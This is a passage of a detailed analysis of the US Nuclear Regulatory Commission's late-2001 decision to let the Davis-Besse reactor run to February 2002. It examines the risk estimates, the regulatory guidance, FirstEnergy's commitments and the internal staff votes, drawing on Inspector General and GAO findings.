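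Long's account suggests how both sides could be partly right. He wrote that for months the staff had discussed two possible grounds for an order, a violation or a risk too high to count as adequate protection. Management decided that the staff had not adequately demonstrated either, and then used the numerical risk guidelines to develop a rationale for not issuing the order. If so, management rejected the first ground for lack of proof and the second on a separate judgment about risk. The Inspector General's finding accounts well for the first decision but not for the second.

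Long was troubled that management would not use results from other plants to judge whether an uninspected one was breaking the rules. He found this ironic, because managers accepted risk assessments that also relied on data from other plants and from laboratories.

Long argued that an order to inspect differs from a citation for a violation because its purpose is to enforce a request for information. Requiring proof first would be "intractable circular logic", since the proof is the information the agency is asking for. He thought the NRC should instead weigh the burden of the inspection against its importance and use judgment where data were missing. He thought the existing evidence was enough because all six similar plants had leaked, the required inspections could not detect such leaks, and undetected leaks had already produced cracks about half as long as those that would eject a nozzle.

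The weak point of Long's argument is that the order would have stopped a working power station, so FirstEnergy could fairly have called it a shutdown order, whatever its purpose. But the inspection required a shutdown, and Long did not claim that the burden of shutting down was irrelevant. His argument is sound on the narrower question of proof. An agency with strong indirect evidence of a defect should not have to confirm it before ordering the only inspection that could do so.

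### Litigation, the lawyers and a telephone call

Some staff worried about defending the order in a legal challenge. A senior official told the Inspector General that litigation was very burdensome for the NRC, so the agency tried to position itself early for a "guaranteed win". He said it was reluctant to act when an issue was "gray", and that he considered Davis-Besse gray.

The NRC's Office of the General Counsel raised no legal objection to the order. A senior attorney there told the investigators that his office had agreed the order was lawful, and that whether to issue it was a technical and policy judgment for the staff. One commissioner's legal counsel thought the order's technical positions were fully supported.

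The order initially needed only adequate evidence, a much lower standard than a guaranteed win at a hearing. The staff had good evidence of a leak, but their choice of December 31 was harder to defend. At a hearing, FirstEnergy could have asked the same questions about the date as the commissioners' assistants, with witnesses answering under oath.

FENOC might not have challenged a shutdown order. Its president, whom NIRS's letter names as Robert Saunders, told the Inspector General that he had spoken to Collins shortly before the order went to the commissioners on November 21. He said he had told Collins that a formal order was unnecessary because the company would shut Davis-Besse down voluntarily before December 31 if the technical staff remained unconvinced that the plant could run safely until late March. He said a telephone call from the NRC would be enough. Collins confirmed that the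 plant's management had told the NRC it would shut down without an order if the agency decided that was necessary. The Inspector General concluded that the fear of litigation had been unfounded.

Saunders gave this account in October 2002, seven months after the cavity was discovered, when the company had good reason to appear cooperative. In the fall of 2001 it had resisted an early shutdown for weeks. Collins confirmed the offer, though, which makes it credible, and the condition that Saunders described seems to have been met. On November 21 Collins wrote that FirstEnergy had not justified delaying its inspection beyond December 31. A senior manager telephoned Saunders about six days later to tell him about the order and ask what the company could offer to persuade the NRC not to issue it, but did not tell him that the reactor had to shut down.

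### Collins's doubts about the order

Collins told the Inspector General that on November 21 he was not prepared to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis for it. He said he had sent it up only to put the Commission "on notice" that an order might be needed, so dropping it a week later was not a change of position.

In the fourth finding, the Inspector General contrasted Collins's statement that he "never intended to actually issue" the order with the documents, which were hard to reconcile with it. In the November 16 memorandum to Travers, Collins had called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past December 31 without the inspections. In the November 21 memorandum, he had written that he intended to issue the order five days after Travers informed the commissioners. Travers and every office that reviewed the order had agreed to it, and nobody else the investigators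 interviewed questioned its regulatory basis.

That wording is stronger than the account of the interview in the body of the report, which says that Collins was not prepared to issue the order on November 21 and was waiting for more information from FirstEnergy. He may still have been willing to issue it later. The covering memorandum also supports part of his account, since it allowed for new information from the company and said that a commitment to shut down by December 31 would make the order unnecessary.

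The commissioners replied that no senior staff member remembered Collins raising such doubts. They said that they and all the relevant senior managers had believed the NRC clearly had grounds to order a shutdown if FirstEnergy could not justify a later date. They had "no doubt" the order would have gone out in that case.

This was meant as a rebuttal, but it supports the Inspector General's main point that the order had a sound legal basis. Collins told the investigators otherwise, but the two accounts are compatible if he kept his doubts to himself. The commissioners' confidence that he would have issued the order is harder to accept, because the decision was his and he had told the investigators he thought he lacked the grounds. If he had doubts on November 21, he left them out of the memorandum he sent Travers that day.

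## Estimating the risk of running past the deadline

By late November the staff had good evidence that a nozzle at Davis-Besse was leaking. To decide whether the reactor could run until February, they also needed to know how likely a nozzle was to break off before then and, if one did, how likely the fuel was to be damaged. They used probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's standard method for estimating the likelihood of rare accidents.

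### How the method works

Accidents that damage a reactor's fuel are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead divide an accident into steps for which they have some evidence, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. They begin with an *initiating event*, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often it happens per year. Then they draw an *event tree*, which lists the safety systems that must work after the event and branches at each one into success or failure. For each system they draw a *fault tree*, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and people into the chance that the whole system fails. Adding up the branches that end in damaged fuel gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage once the initiating event has happened. Then:

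core damage frequency = frequency of the initiating event × conditional core damage probability

Core damage frequency is a rate per year. Engineers multiply it by the length of a period in years to estimate the probability of core damage over that period. This is accurate enough when the result is small. Much of the later argument about Davis-Besse was over whether to compare the frequency or the probability with the NRC's limits.

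The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory had estimated the risk of core damage at Davis-Besse for the NRC. For a medium-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which a hole of two to four inches opens in the pressure boundary, it used a generic frequency of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 25,000 years. It put the chance of core damage after such a break at 2.5 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 400. Multiplying the two gives a core damage frequency of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about half a percent of the plant's total from all the accidents in the study.

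Most of that 1 in 400 came from the chance that the operators would fail to switch the emergency pumps to a second water source in time. After a break, the pumps first replace the lost water from a large outdoor tank. Before the tank runs dry, the operators have to realign the pumps by hand to draw from the sump, the low point of the containment building where the spilled water collects. If they fail, the core loses its cooling.

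### The chance of losing a nozzle

An ejected nozzle would leave a hole of about the same size, so the staff could keep the second half of this calculation. They had to replace the first half, the generic frequency, because it did not account for cracked nozzles.

FirstEnergy, with help from its contractor Framatome, estimated how often a nozzle would be ejected. The company counted 16 leaking nozzles at five sister reactors and assumed that all the leaks had appeared within the last two 18-month fuel cycles. Sixteen leaks in 15 reactor-years is about 1.1 a year for each reactor. The company then allowed for the time a crack needs to grow around a nozzle, and for a 5 percent chance that its inspectors had looked at a leaking nozzle and missed the signs. The result was 2.6 × 10⁻³ ejections a year, or a 1 in 390 chance each year.

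FirstEnergy calculated the risk for 65 nozzles and left out the four at the center of the head, which it had never examined. It had found no sign of a gap around those four, and it reasoned that they could not develop circumferential cracks without one. The NRC staff had taken the lack of a gap to mean that a leak there might not show. According to an NRC status report of November 20, quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a circumferential crack had been found at one of those four positions at Oconee 3 within the past week. So the staff had a reason to doubt the company's assumption before they made their decision. The 2002 inspection at Davis-Besse found cracks through the walls of three central nozzles.

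The staff also distrusted the past inspections. They told GAO in February 2004 that they had kept the company's crack growth and failure rates but assumed that inspectors would not have found a leak. That raised the estimate thirteenfold, to 3.4 × 10⁻² a year. Jin Chung, an NRC risk analyst, then lowered it to 2.0 × 10⁻² by replacing a deliberately pessimistic assumption about the cracks with a central one, to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics".

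The staff used an estimate of a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident, 500 times the generic frequency for a break of that size. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the NRC's design criteria, which call for an "extremely low" probability of gross rupture of the pressure boundary. When the agency finally gave its written reasons in December 2002, it said it did not believe Davis-Besse had to show strict conformance with this requirement.

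The figure's origin is unclear. GAO had hired three consultants, John Lee and Gary Was of the University of Michigan and Thomas Pigford of the University of California, Berkeley, who had served on the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. They interviewed about a dozen people who had worked on the Davis-Besse case and got four different answers about its source. Some NRC documents attributed the figure to William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory, who had run a five-step simulation of crack sizes, growth and failure times. But Shack's results did not match it, and the staff had apparently set his work aside as preliminary. The February 2004 account also conflicts with the agency's written reasons from December 2002, which said that the staff had given credit for the 1996 inspection.

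### Seven weeks, or a tenth of a year

The staff used FirstEnergy's figure of 2.7 × 10⁻³ for the chance of core damage after a nozzle failed, which is close to the Idaho laboratory's figure. They multiplied it by the chance of a nozzle failing to estimate the risk of core damage.

| Step | Value | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle failure causing a loss-of-coolant accident, per year | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 1 in 50 |
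| Core damage if that happens | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 370 |
| Added core damage frequency, per year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 18,500 |
| Added probability of core damage, December 31 to February 16, by simple scaling | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 140,000 |
| The same probability as the NRC reported it | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 200,000 |

The last two rows should agree. December 31 to February 16 is 47 days, or 0.13 of a year, and 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ times 0.13 is 7.0 × 10⁻⁶. In their appendix to GAO's report, the consultants wrote that the NRC had "rounded off" 7.0 to 5.0, which they said was about the same as treating seven weeks as a tenth of a year. GAO wrote in a footnote to the same report that the NRC had actually used a tenth of a year. That gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC then lowered to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ "to account for uncertainties".

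The footnote is probably right, because it also explains the NRC's estimate of the chance of a nozzle ejection during the extension. That estimate was about 2 × 10⁻³, a tenth of the annual figure. Multiplying the annual figure by 0.13 would have given 2.6 × 10⁻³.

Using a tenth of a year made the risk look about 23 percent smaller than the staff's inputs implied, and lowering the result to 5.0 brought the difference to nearly 30 percent. These errors are small compared with the others in this estimate, and they did not move the result across any of the NRC's limits. The second adjustment is odder, because uncertainty about a risk is not normally a reason to round it down.

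### The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174

The staff took their limits from Regulatory Guide 1.174, part of the license-amendment guidance behind the draft order. The guide, issued in 1998, sorts proposed license changes into what GAO describes as three bands, based on how much the changes would add to the core damage frequency.

| Added core damage frequency | Treatment under the guide |
|---|---|
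| 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year or more | The NRC generally does not approve the change |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year | The criterion is marginally met, and the NRC considers approval after additional analysis |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year or less | The NRC generally considers approval without more analysis |

The staff's figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year is more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a change. It would have nearly doubled the plant's existing total. On a November 30 slide for the commissioners' assistants, the staff put that total at 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, excluding external events such as earthquakes.

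The same slide put the added frequency between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a roughly 120-fold range, without counting the measures FirstEnergy had offered to reduce the risk. If the 2.7 × 10⁻³ figure is held fixed, that range corresponds to a yearly chance of losing a nozzle between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 21. The low estimate fell near the bottom of the middle band. The high estimate was 13 times the threshold for refusal, and an increase that large would have tripled the plant's total risk.

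In a status report dated the same day, the staff wrote that continued operation could produce values "above the normally accepted guidelines" of two regulatory guides, including 1.174. They added that the consequences would still not amount to undue risk.

### Was it 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁶?

GAO concluded in 2004 that the estimate had exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts. Travers replied for the agency that this was "not factually correct" and that the right figure was 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, which put Davis-Besse within the guide's acceptable bounds. According to the NRC, 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was an intermediate figure for a reactor running a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The staff had multiplied it by the fraction of the year in question to get an annual average. The agency argued that without this multiplication, seven weeks of operation would seem as risky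 as a year.

The consultants answered that this calculation assumed no added risk for the other 87 percent of the year. They said the same logic would let anyone make a risk vanish by averaging it over ten years. They compared it to excusing a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car is in the garage for the rest and its average speed is only 10. They found no basis for the averaging in NRC guidance. GAO found no trace of the calculation before February 2004, by which time the consultants had challenged the estimate. Two months earlier, an NRC manager, Richard Barrett, had given them a different defense, that the guide's limits applied to probabilities, not frequencies.

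The NRC was right that duration matters. The driver's chance of a crash depends on how long the car is on the road, so the analogy proves less than the consultants thought. But the average depends on which twelve months the staff choose. It would have been much higher for the twelve months ending on February 16, 2002, because the reactor would have been running with cracked nozzles for most or all of that time.

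The consultants allowed for duration in a better way, by calculating the probability for the seven weeks and comparing it with limits written for probabilities. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 sets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the staff's figure was at least ten times higher. The agency objected that this limit covers safety equipment that is out of service for a few hours. GAO conceded that the guide was not directly relevant, but said an NRC official had named it as one the staff used. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, fits the case better. It allowed a plant to accept an added probability as high as 1 × 10⁻⁵ if its owner assessed the factors that the number left out and took steps to manage the risk.

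By that measure the seven weeks were in a gray zone. The NRC's own estimate, an added frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, is in a similar range, the guide's middle band, where the NRC is supposed to do more analysis before it agrees. GAO found no records from the time of the decision that showed an in-depth analysis or explained why the NRC accepted the estimate.

### What the estimate left out

The consultants' most serious objection was that the staff had modeled only one way for the head to fail, in which circumferential cracks grew until a nozzle came off. The staff ignored axial cracks, which also let water out, and the possibility that boric acid in that water could corrode the steel.

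The staff expected a leak to leave only dry, harmless crystals. The consultants considered this unsafe to assume because the remaining acid becomes more concentrated as the water boils away, and the concentrated liquid evaporates more slowly. Leaking water also had to travel six to eight inches up a narrow crevice beside the nozzle, which gave the acid room to concentrate before it reached the surface. In laboratory tests, boric acid dripping onto hot carbon steel had corroded it at about four inches a year. The Electric Power Research Institute had published such tests in a 1998 report. An NRC official told the consultants that the staff had not considered the tests because the institute never formally submitted the report. The institute had not submitted it because the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

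In its reply the NRC pointed out that the leaks at the six sister plants had left only small amounts of dry crystals and had not corroded the heads. It had also understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned old deposits off the head. These are fair points about what the staff could have foreseen, and the consultants already knew about the cavity when they wrote. But in an internal memorandum of December 1994, the NRC had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. It had set the problem aside because the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. Nobody added this corrosion to the event tree, even with a low probability. In early 2004 the agency still could not tell the consultants how much risk the cavity had added.

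The consultants' second objection was that the staff had never calculated how uncertain the estimate was. The usual method is to give each input a range of plausible values, run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and report the spread of the results. The NRC confirmed that it had not done this for the November 2001 figures. Staff told the consultants that their results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but did not explain why. That claim is hard to reconcile with the hundredfold range on their own slide. Even if it were true and the estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year were three times too high, the correct figure would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, still above the guide's threshold for refusal.

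The consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the number was of "questionable value". They may have been too harsh on the part the staff did model. After the inspection, the NRC's regional office re-estimated the frequency of a nozzle failure at 3.0 × 10⁻² a year, only 1.5 times the November 2001 figure.

The other half of the calculation, the 1 in 370 chance of core damage, also had a weakness because it depended on the pumps being able to draw water from the sump. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service noted in a February 2003 statement to the commissioners that the screens on the Davis-Besse sump had since turned out to be far too small. If debris from a break could have blocked them, an ejected nozzle was more dangerous than the staff had assumed, even if the operators did everything right.

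### Five principles, three verdicts

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a change should satisfy five principles, only one of which concerns the added risk. The others call for the plant to meet current regulations, keep its *defense in depth* (several independent barriers, so that no single failure releases radiation), and keep sufficient safety margins, and for someone to monitor the effect of the change.

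In mid-September 2001, the staff found that Davis-Besse met only the first of the principles. They made the same finding in the draft order, then changed it twice.

| Principle | Draft order, November 21, 2001 | Staff slide, November 30, 2001 | Written reasons, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current regulations met | Met | Probably not met, if someone inspected today | Met |
| Defense in depth | Not met | One of three barriers probably degraded, though the containment is large | Met |
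| Sufficient safety margins | Not met | Margins probably reduced | Met |
| Small added risk | Not met | A range of numbers, with no verdict | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not until an inspection | Not addressed |

In the draft order that Travers had sent to the commissioners, Collins gave two reasons for finding that Davis-Besse did not meet the fourth principle. If a nozzle was close to failing, the core damage frequency could approach the conditional figure of 2.7 × 10⁻³, hundreds of times the limit. The staff also knew too little about the number and size of the cracks to conclude that a failure was unlikely enough.

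By November 30, nine days later, the staff had dropped the order, and they used the slide to help explain their decision to the commissioners' assistants. Gunter and Lochbaum read it as an admission that Davis-Besse failed four principles and passed only the fourth. The slide has no verdict on the fourth, but their reading fits the decision, since the other four entries are all unfavorable and some officials later told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate. The staff had thus reversed their November 21 assessment that the plant met the rules but was too risky, and now held that it was probably breaking the rules but that the risk was acceptable.

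The reactor had not changed, but the staff reversed their finding on the first principle because they compared the plant with different requirements. In the order, Collins compared it with the inspection code, which FirstEnergy had followed. On the slide, the staff compared it with the license's ban on leaks and the design criteria, which a cracked nozzle would violate. The second interpretation of the principle is more sensible, since a plant can violate a ban on leaks even if nobody has found the leak. By December 2002, the agency had returned to the first interpretation.

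The change on the fourth principle is harder to defend, because Collins had objected that the uncertainty was too great, and the range on the slide shows that it still was. The staff did now have a number where Collins had said they could not justify one, and they were considering seven weeks instead of an open-ended period.

The written reasons are the least convincing of the three. The staff concluded in them that all three barriers against a release of radiation had been intact and reliable, although on November 30, 2001, they had thought one was probably degraded. They found the safety margins sufficient because even the largest cracks at other plants had been well short of breaking a nozzle. That was equally true when Collins signed his memorandum. The agency told GAO that the fifth principle was irrelevant to a decision covering about six weeks. With hindsight, the regional office found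 in February 2003 that Davis-Besse had violated all five.

If a plant has to satisfy every principle, Davis-Besse did not pass either assessment from November 2001. The staff took the first as grounds for a shutdown but went ahead with the extension despite the second. GAO found nothing in the guide about which principle should count most or what to do when a plant fails some of them.

### How far to trust the number

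The officials who made the decision disagreed about how to use the estimate. Sheron told the consultants that he treated it as a "calibration point" and that it mattered little unless it was wildly extreme. Another official said he had ignored it. A third wanted the NRC to order the shutdown because he thought the data on cracking were too poor to support any such calculation. According to the NRC's deputy executive director for reactor programs, Davis-Besse was really the first time the agency had used this kind of reasoning for an operational decision.

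The estimate was useful for some purposes. It put a rough upper limit on the danger from a nozzle. Even if one had been certain to fail before February 16, the chance of core damage would have been about 1 in 370, provided the backup systems were as good as the staff believed. The estimate also showed that the main uncertainty was how likely a break was. FirstEnergy and the Idaho laboratory nearly agreed on what would happen after a break, but estimates of its likelihood differed by a factor of a hundred. The staff would have learned little from more analysis of the pumps and most of what they needed from inspecting the nozzles.

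The estimate could also help to compare shutdown dates, since an error in the annual rate changes the added risk for every date by the same proportion. At 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, running until March 30, as FirstEnergy first wanted, would have added 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. Stopping on February 16 reduced that to 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, and stopping on December 31 would have reduced it to zero.

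It was much weaker evidence that the risk was acceptable. A single figure from a range that runs from well under a limit to far over it cannot show which side of the limit the plant is on. A middle value is also misleading, because the few bad cases contribute most of the risk. In the Idaho study, the median estimate of Davis-Besse's total core damage frequency was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but the mean was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about three times higher. Someone deciding whether to accept a risk should use the mean, but the staff skipped the uncertainty analysis they needed to calculate it.

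The estimate also left out corrosion. The consultants claimed that a proper analysis including it would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown", but they could not know that. An analyst in November 2001 would have had to guess how likely the corrosion was, and might well have guessed low given the clean results at the sister plants. The staff should still have treated 5 × 10⁻⁶ as the risk from one kind of failure, with the rest of the risk unknown.

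The reactor then ran for seven weeks without an accident, but this is almost no evidence that the estimate was right. If the true chance of core damage had been 1 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the staff's estimate, the reactor would still have had a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding it.

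## Accepting the company's offer instead of issuing the order

In the last week of November 2001, the staff weighed the risk estimate together with an offer from FirstEnergy. Collins accepted the offer two days after the company first put it in writing.

### From November 26 to December 4

According to NIRS, FirstEnergy told NRC managers in a conference call on Monday, November 26, that it could shut down for refueling on February 16 at the earliest and would prefer to inspect the nozzles then. The company had evidently also proposed running the reactor at a lower temperature, because Allen Hiser estimated the effect of that change the same day.

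The Inspector General's account begins a day later, on or about November 27, when Collins told a senior manager to let the company know that the order was with the Commission. The manager telephoned Saunders, FirstEnergy's nuclear president, and asked what steps might persuade the NRC not to issue the order. The staff had a list of steps by that afternoon.

The bargaining probably started earlier than that. At about 8:30 that morning, Rod Cook of FirstEnergy emailed the NRC a draft of the company's letter, *Supplemental Information Regarding Inspection Plans and Commitments*. He wrote that its plans had come up in several telephone calls over the previous few days, and asked whether this could be "an acceptable proposal to resolve this issue". Either the manager called Saunders before November 27, or the two staffs had largely worked out the offer before the call.

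Whenever the call took place, Saunders learned from it that the order was ready and that the NRC might drop it. FirstEnergy conceded nothing about safety in return. In the draft letter, it still maintained that the plant could run safely until late March and described the earlier date as "further conservatism" in its decision making.

On Wednesday, November 28, FirstEnergy presented a revised risk estimate at a public meeting in Rockville, Maryland, and formally committed to its offer. The staff then met privately for several hours and voted twice. On Thursday Collins decided to let the plant run until February 16, and the staff briefed Travers. On Friday the company confirmed its commitments by letter, and the staff briefed the commissioners' assistants. The NRC accepted the offer by letter and telephone on Tuesday, December 4.

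NIRS quotes the Inspector General's record of an October 2002 interview in which Saunders said that Collins may have told him on November 28, before Saunders left NRC headquarters, that the agency would accept the offer. If so, the company knew the outcome before Collins had spoken to the staff who opposed it. But Saunders was unsure, and he was recalling a conversation from eleven months earlier.

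Nothing forced the staff to decide that week. The five working days in Travers's memorandum made November 29 the earliest date for issuing the order but set no deadline. The staff could have waited until December 11 and still given FirstEnergy its 20 days to answer before the end of the year. That would have left them nearly two weeks to study the offer, and during those two weeks they found out they had misunderstood part of it. In *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, Gunter and Lochbaum ask how deliberate a review of less than 24 hours could have been. This is a fair criticism of the staff's review of the commitments, but not of their work on the nozzles, which had gone on for months.

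### What the five commitments were worth

Travers listed the five commitments in a memorandum to the commissioners. The percentages below are FirstEnergy's estimates from its November 30 letter.

| Commitment | Claimed effect | Compared with the draft order |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down by February 16 | 42 fewer days of running than the company had planned | 47 more days of running |
| Inspect every nozzle visually and with tests that can find cracks in the metal, and analyze any cracks | None before the shutdown | More thorough than the order required |
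| Lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F | Cracks grow 16 percent more slowly | Not in the order |
| Put off maintenance and testing of backup safety systems | Core damage 17 percent less likely if a nozzle fails | Not in the order |
| Train operators and provide "dedicated personnel" | Core damage 17 percent less likely if a nozzle fails | Not in the order |

Richard Barrett, the NRC manager who later defended the risk estimate to GAO's consultants, compared the possible shutdown dates in a November 27 email quoted by Gunter and Lochbaum. He counted one unit of crack growth for each month of running at 605°F, starting from about December 1. For the company's offer, he counted two and a half months at 0.84 of the normal growth rate, or 2.1 units. The last column below converts his units to degrees of cracking around the nozzle, using the rate of roughly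 5 degrees a month implied by Hiser's estimate.

| Shutdown | Units of growth | Approximate growth in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | 1 | 5 |
| February 16, reactor cooled | 2.1 | 10 |
| February 16, reactor not cooled | 2.5 | 12 |
| March 31 | 4 | 20 |

"That's a pretty good compromise," Barrett wrote. The offer removed 1.9 of the three units that separated the two sides, 1.5 through the earlier date and 0.4 through cooling. These figures slightly overstate the reduction, because FirstEnergy's draft letter promised the lower temperature only by December 16. Counting two weeks at full heat brings the total to about 2.2 units.

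Hiser's figure of 0.8 degrees of crack growth a month is another measure of the same reduction, and it comes to less than two degrees over two months, even at the deliberately high growth rate he used. His figure and Barrett's agree closely, but a 16 percent reduction sounds more substantial than two degrees on a nozzle that might already be cracked through 165 degrees.

Gunter and Lochbaum accused FirstEnergy of making up the 16 percent. They had read it as a cut in the risk of core damage, which a two-degree difference could hardly justify. Barrett used it as a cut in the crack growth rate, and for that the number is reasonable. Engineers usually scale growth rates with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how reactions speed up with heat. With an activation energy of 130 kilojoules per mole, a common value for crack growth in Alloy 600, the equation gives 16 percent for this change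 in temperature.

Barrett's comparison is weak because he measured the offer against the two sides' positions. FirstEnergy's date came from its refueling schedule, and the staff had no technical basis for theirs, so a date between them was not necessarily safe. Gunter and Lochbaum point out that an immediate shutdown would have allowed less than one unit of growth. More importantly, the units measure only new growth, but the danger depended mainly on how large the cracks already were, which neither the date nor the cooling changed.

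The inspection was the one part of the offer that went further than the order. Under the order, a qualified visual examination of every nozzle could have been enough. FirstEnergy offered both that examination and tests of the metal in every nozzle. The company had promised the visual examination back in September, and the staff noted that the industry code already required owners to characterize any cracks they found. The new tests would give the NRC more information about the nozzles but would not make the reactor safer before February 16.

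The order would also have kept the plant shut until the staff accepted the results, a condition Travers did not list among the company's commitments. The company made these commitments in a letter, which did not change the license as an order would have. According to the NRC index of released records, the staff were still exchanging emails in mid-December about how to check the commitments.

FirstEnergy also offered to postpone some maintenance on the safety systems. Maintenance can take a pump out of service, so postponing it makes it more likely that every pump will work after a break. Gunter and Lochbaum thought this contradicted the NRC's past practice, because it had often let owners do maintenance while a reactor was running on the ground that it did not reduce safety. But maintenance improves reliability over years, and a plant with an unusually high chance of a break for a few weeks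 has good reason to postpone it. The commitment was sensible but loosely worded. FirstEnergy's draft promised to postpone only work that could "prudently be deferred", which left the company to judge what that meant.

In the draft letter of November 27, FirstEnergy mentioned extra training for operators but did not list it as a formal commitment, and it did not mention a dedicated operator. The offer included one by the following day. This addressed an important weakness, the manual switch of the pumps to the sump. Jin Chung reported that the plant's own studies attributed 80 percent of the core damage risk to failure at this step. To achieve the 17 percent improvement FirstEnergy claimed, the dedicated operator would have had to prevent about one in five of those failures.

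The NRC understood that the company would station someone in the control room for this purpose. On December 7 Christine Lipa, an NRC official, reported that she and an inspector at the plant had found that FirstEnergy was not adding anyone. Each day it would brief one of its unlicensed operators and call that person the dedicated operator, who would still have other duties and make the usual rounds of the plant.

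Steven Long doubted that this would help and asked a colleague who specialized in operator performance. Parry (2001), in *Inspections of Davis-Besse's commitments*, replied that licensed operators did the switching from the control room, and that the whole crew concentrated on it when the time came. The dedicated operator could add at most "another pair of eyes" to watch the water level, and did not have to be in the room. Parry could not imagine that this would make the plant significantly safer. He cautioned that he had little information and was assuming that the plant's procedures resembled those at reactors of another design. On December 19 Chung wrote that the staff believed the briefing, the practice with the procedure and a checklist would minimize errors and delay. By then the NRC had accepted the offer, and the Inspector General found no later risk analysis that used the corrected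 description.

Even at face value, the commitments could not have settled the question of risk. Together, the three claimed improvements lower the risk by about 42 percent, on the generous assumption that slower crack growth reduces the chance of a failure by the same proportion. Moving the shutdown from March 30 to February 16 nearly halves the time the reactor would run after December 31. But the staff's low and high estimates of the added core damage frequency differed by a factor of about 120, so even a fourfold reduction in risk would be small compared with the uncertainty.

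Several NRC staff members told the Inspector General that the benefits of running the reactor for less time and at a lower temperature were "intuitive". Others, including senior managers, questioned whether those two measures had any significant value. They may have disagreed partly because they were comparing the offer with different alternatives. The offer was clearly better than running until late March, but it allowed almost seven weeks more operation than the order would have.

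### The split vote and the unanimous one

Between 12 and 16 people attended the private meeting on November 28, including materials and risk specialists, managers and agency lawyers. Collins attended but left before anyone voted. An associate director from his office asked the staff to choose between accepting FirstEnergy's offer and issuing the order, and three people chose the order.

The associate director then asked the same group a narrower question, whether Davis-Besse would have a nozzle ejection or some other event significant for safety if it ran until February 16. Everyone agreed that an ejection was unlikely and that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until then.

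The three could join this agreement without changing their minds, just as an inspector can close a bridge that she expects to stand for another month. The question about ejection covered only the chance of an accident in the next eleven weeks. In choosing between the offer and the order, the staff could consider everything they had argued about since September, including the probable leak, the license's ban on leaks and the nozzles that nobody had examined.

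The associate director's question also shifted the burden of proof. Under the legal test, a lack of information counted against FirstEnergy. A staff member who knew nothing about the cracks at Davis-Besse would have to say that the NRC lacked reasonable assurance that the nozzles were sound, which is a reason to shut the plant. If asked instead whether a nozzle would come off by February, the same person would probably say no, because such accidents are rare. The lack of information would then favor the company, and the plant would keep running.

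Nobody recorded what the staff meant by "unlikely". The agency estimated the chance of an ejection during the extension at about 1 in 500, but a person who thought it was 1 in 20, 25 times as high, would also have called it unlikely. The question covered other significant events too, but one engineer told the Inspector General that corrosion of the head "was not on the radar screen", so in practice the agreement was only about nozzles.

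The question was still worth asking, because Collins needed to know whether anyone thought the reactor was about to have an accident, rather than wanting an order for other reasons. The mistake was to treat the answer as if it settled whether to issue the order. In its reply of January 2003, the Commission cited the unanimous agreement three times and did not mention the three votes for the order.

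On November 29 Collins met the three and asked whether they were comfortable with the outcome of the unanimous vote. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a Differing Professional View or a Differing Professional Opinion, the NRC's two procedures for formal disagreement. Collins and all three confirmed this to the Inspector General.

Their answer is understandable, because they had just agreed that an accident was unlikely, and a formal objection would have had to rest on law or on caution. Long was probably one of the three, as he later wrote to the commissioners about his dissent. His main complaint was about the evidence management would accept, not about an imminent accident. Declining to file a formal objection did not mean that they agreed with the decision, but it did mean that nobody wrote down the case for the order when managers dropped it, and nobody had to answer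 that case.

### The case for the compromise

A February shutdown was easier to defend than the way the staff arrived at it. They had already been willing to let the reactor run until December 31 with a probable leak. Hiser put the critical crack size at 270 degrees, and at his high growth rate a crack would have grown five or six degrees between December 31 and February 16. Anyone who accepted the December date would have needed a particular reason to think the February date was unsafe.

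The agreement also gave the NRC a firm shutdown date without a hearing. The threat of an order had moved the company's outage forward by six weeks and brought a more thorough inspection. Saunders later said a telephone call would have been enough to shut the plant down, so the staff might have got more by insisting, but they could not be sure of that in November.

FirstEnergy had a safety argument in addition to its concerns about cost and fuel supply. In the draft letter, it pointed out that a separate inspection would expose workers to radiation, and that the refueling outage would expose them again a few months later. That exposure was certain, while a nozzle failure was improbable. But the letter gave no dose figures, so the staff could not have used it to weigh the exposure against the risk of a nozzle failure.

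The containment building was another reason for some confidence. In drafts of *Status of the Staff's Review*, a note on the decision, the NRC staff wrote that the estimated risk of a large early release of radiation was generally below the agency's thresholds because the building was large. This made harm to the public less likely than damage to the core, but it was a weaker argument for leaving the plant on line, given the NRC's principle of defense in depth.

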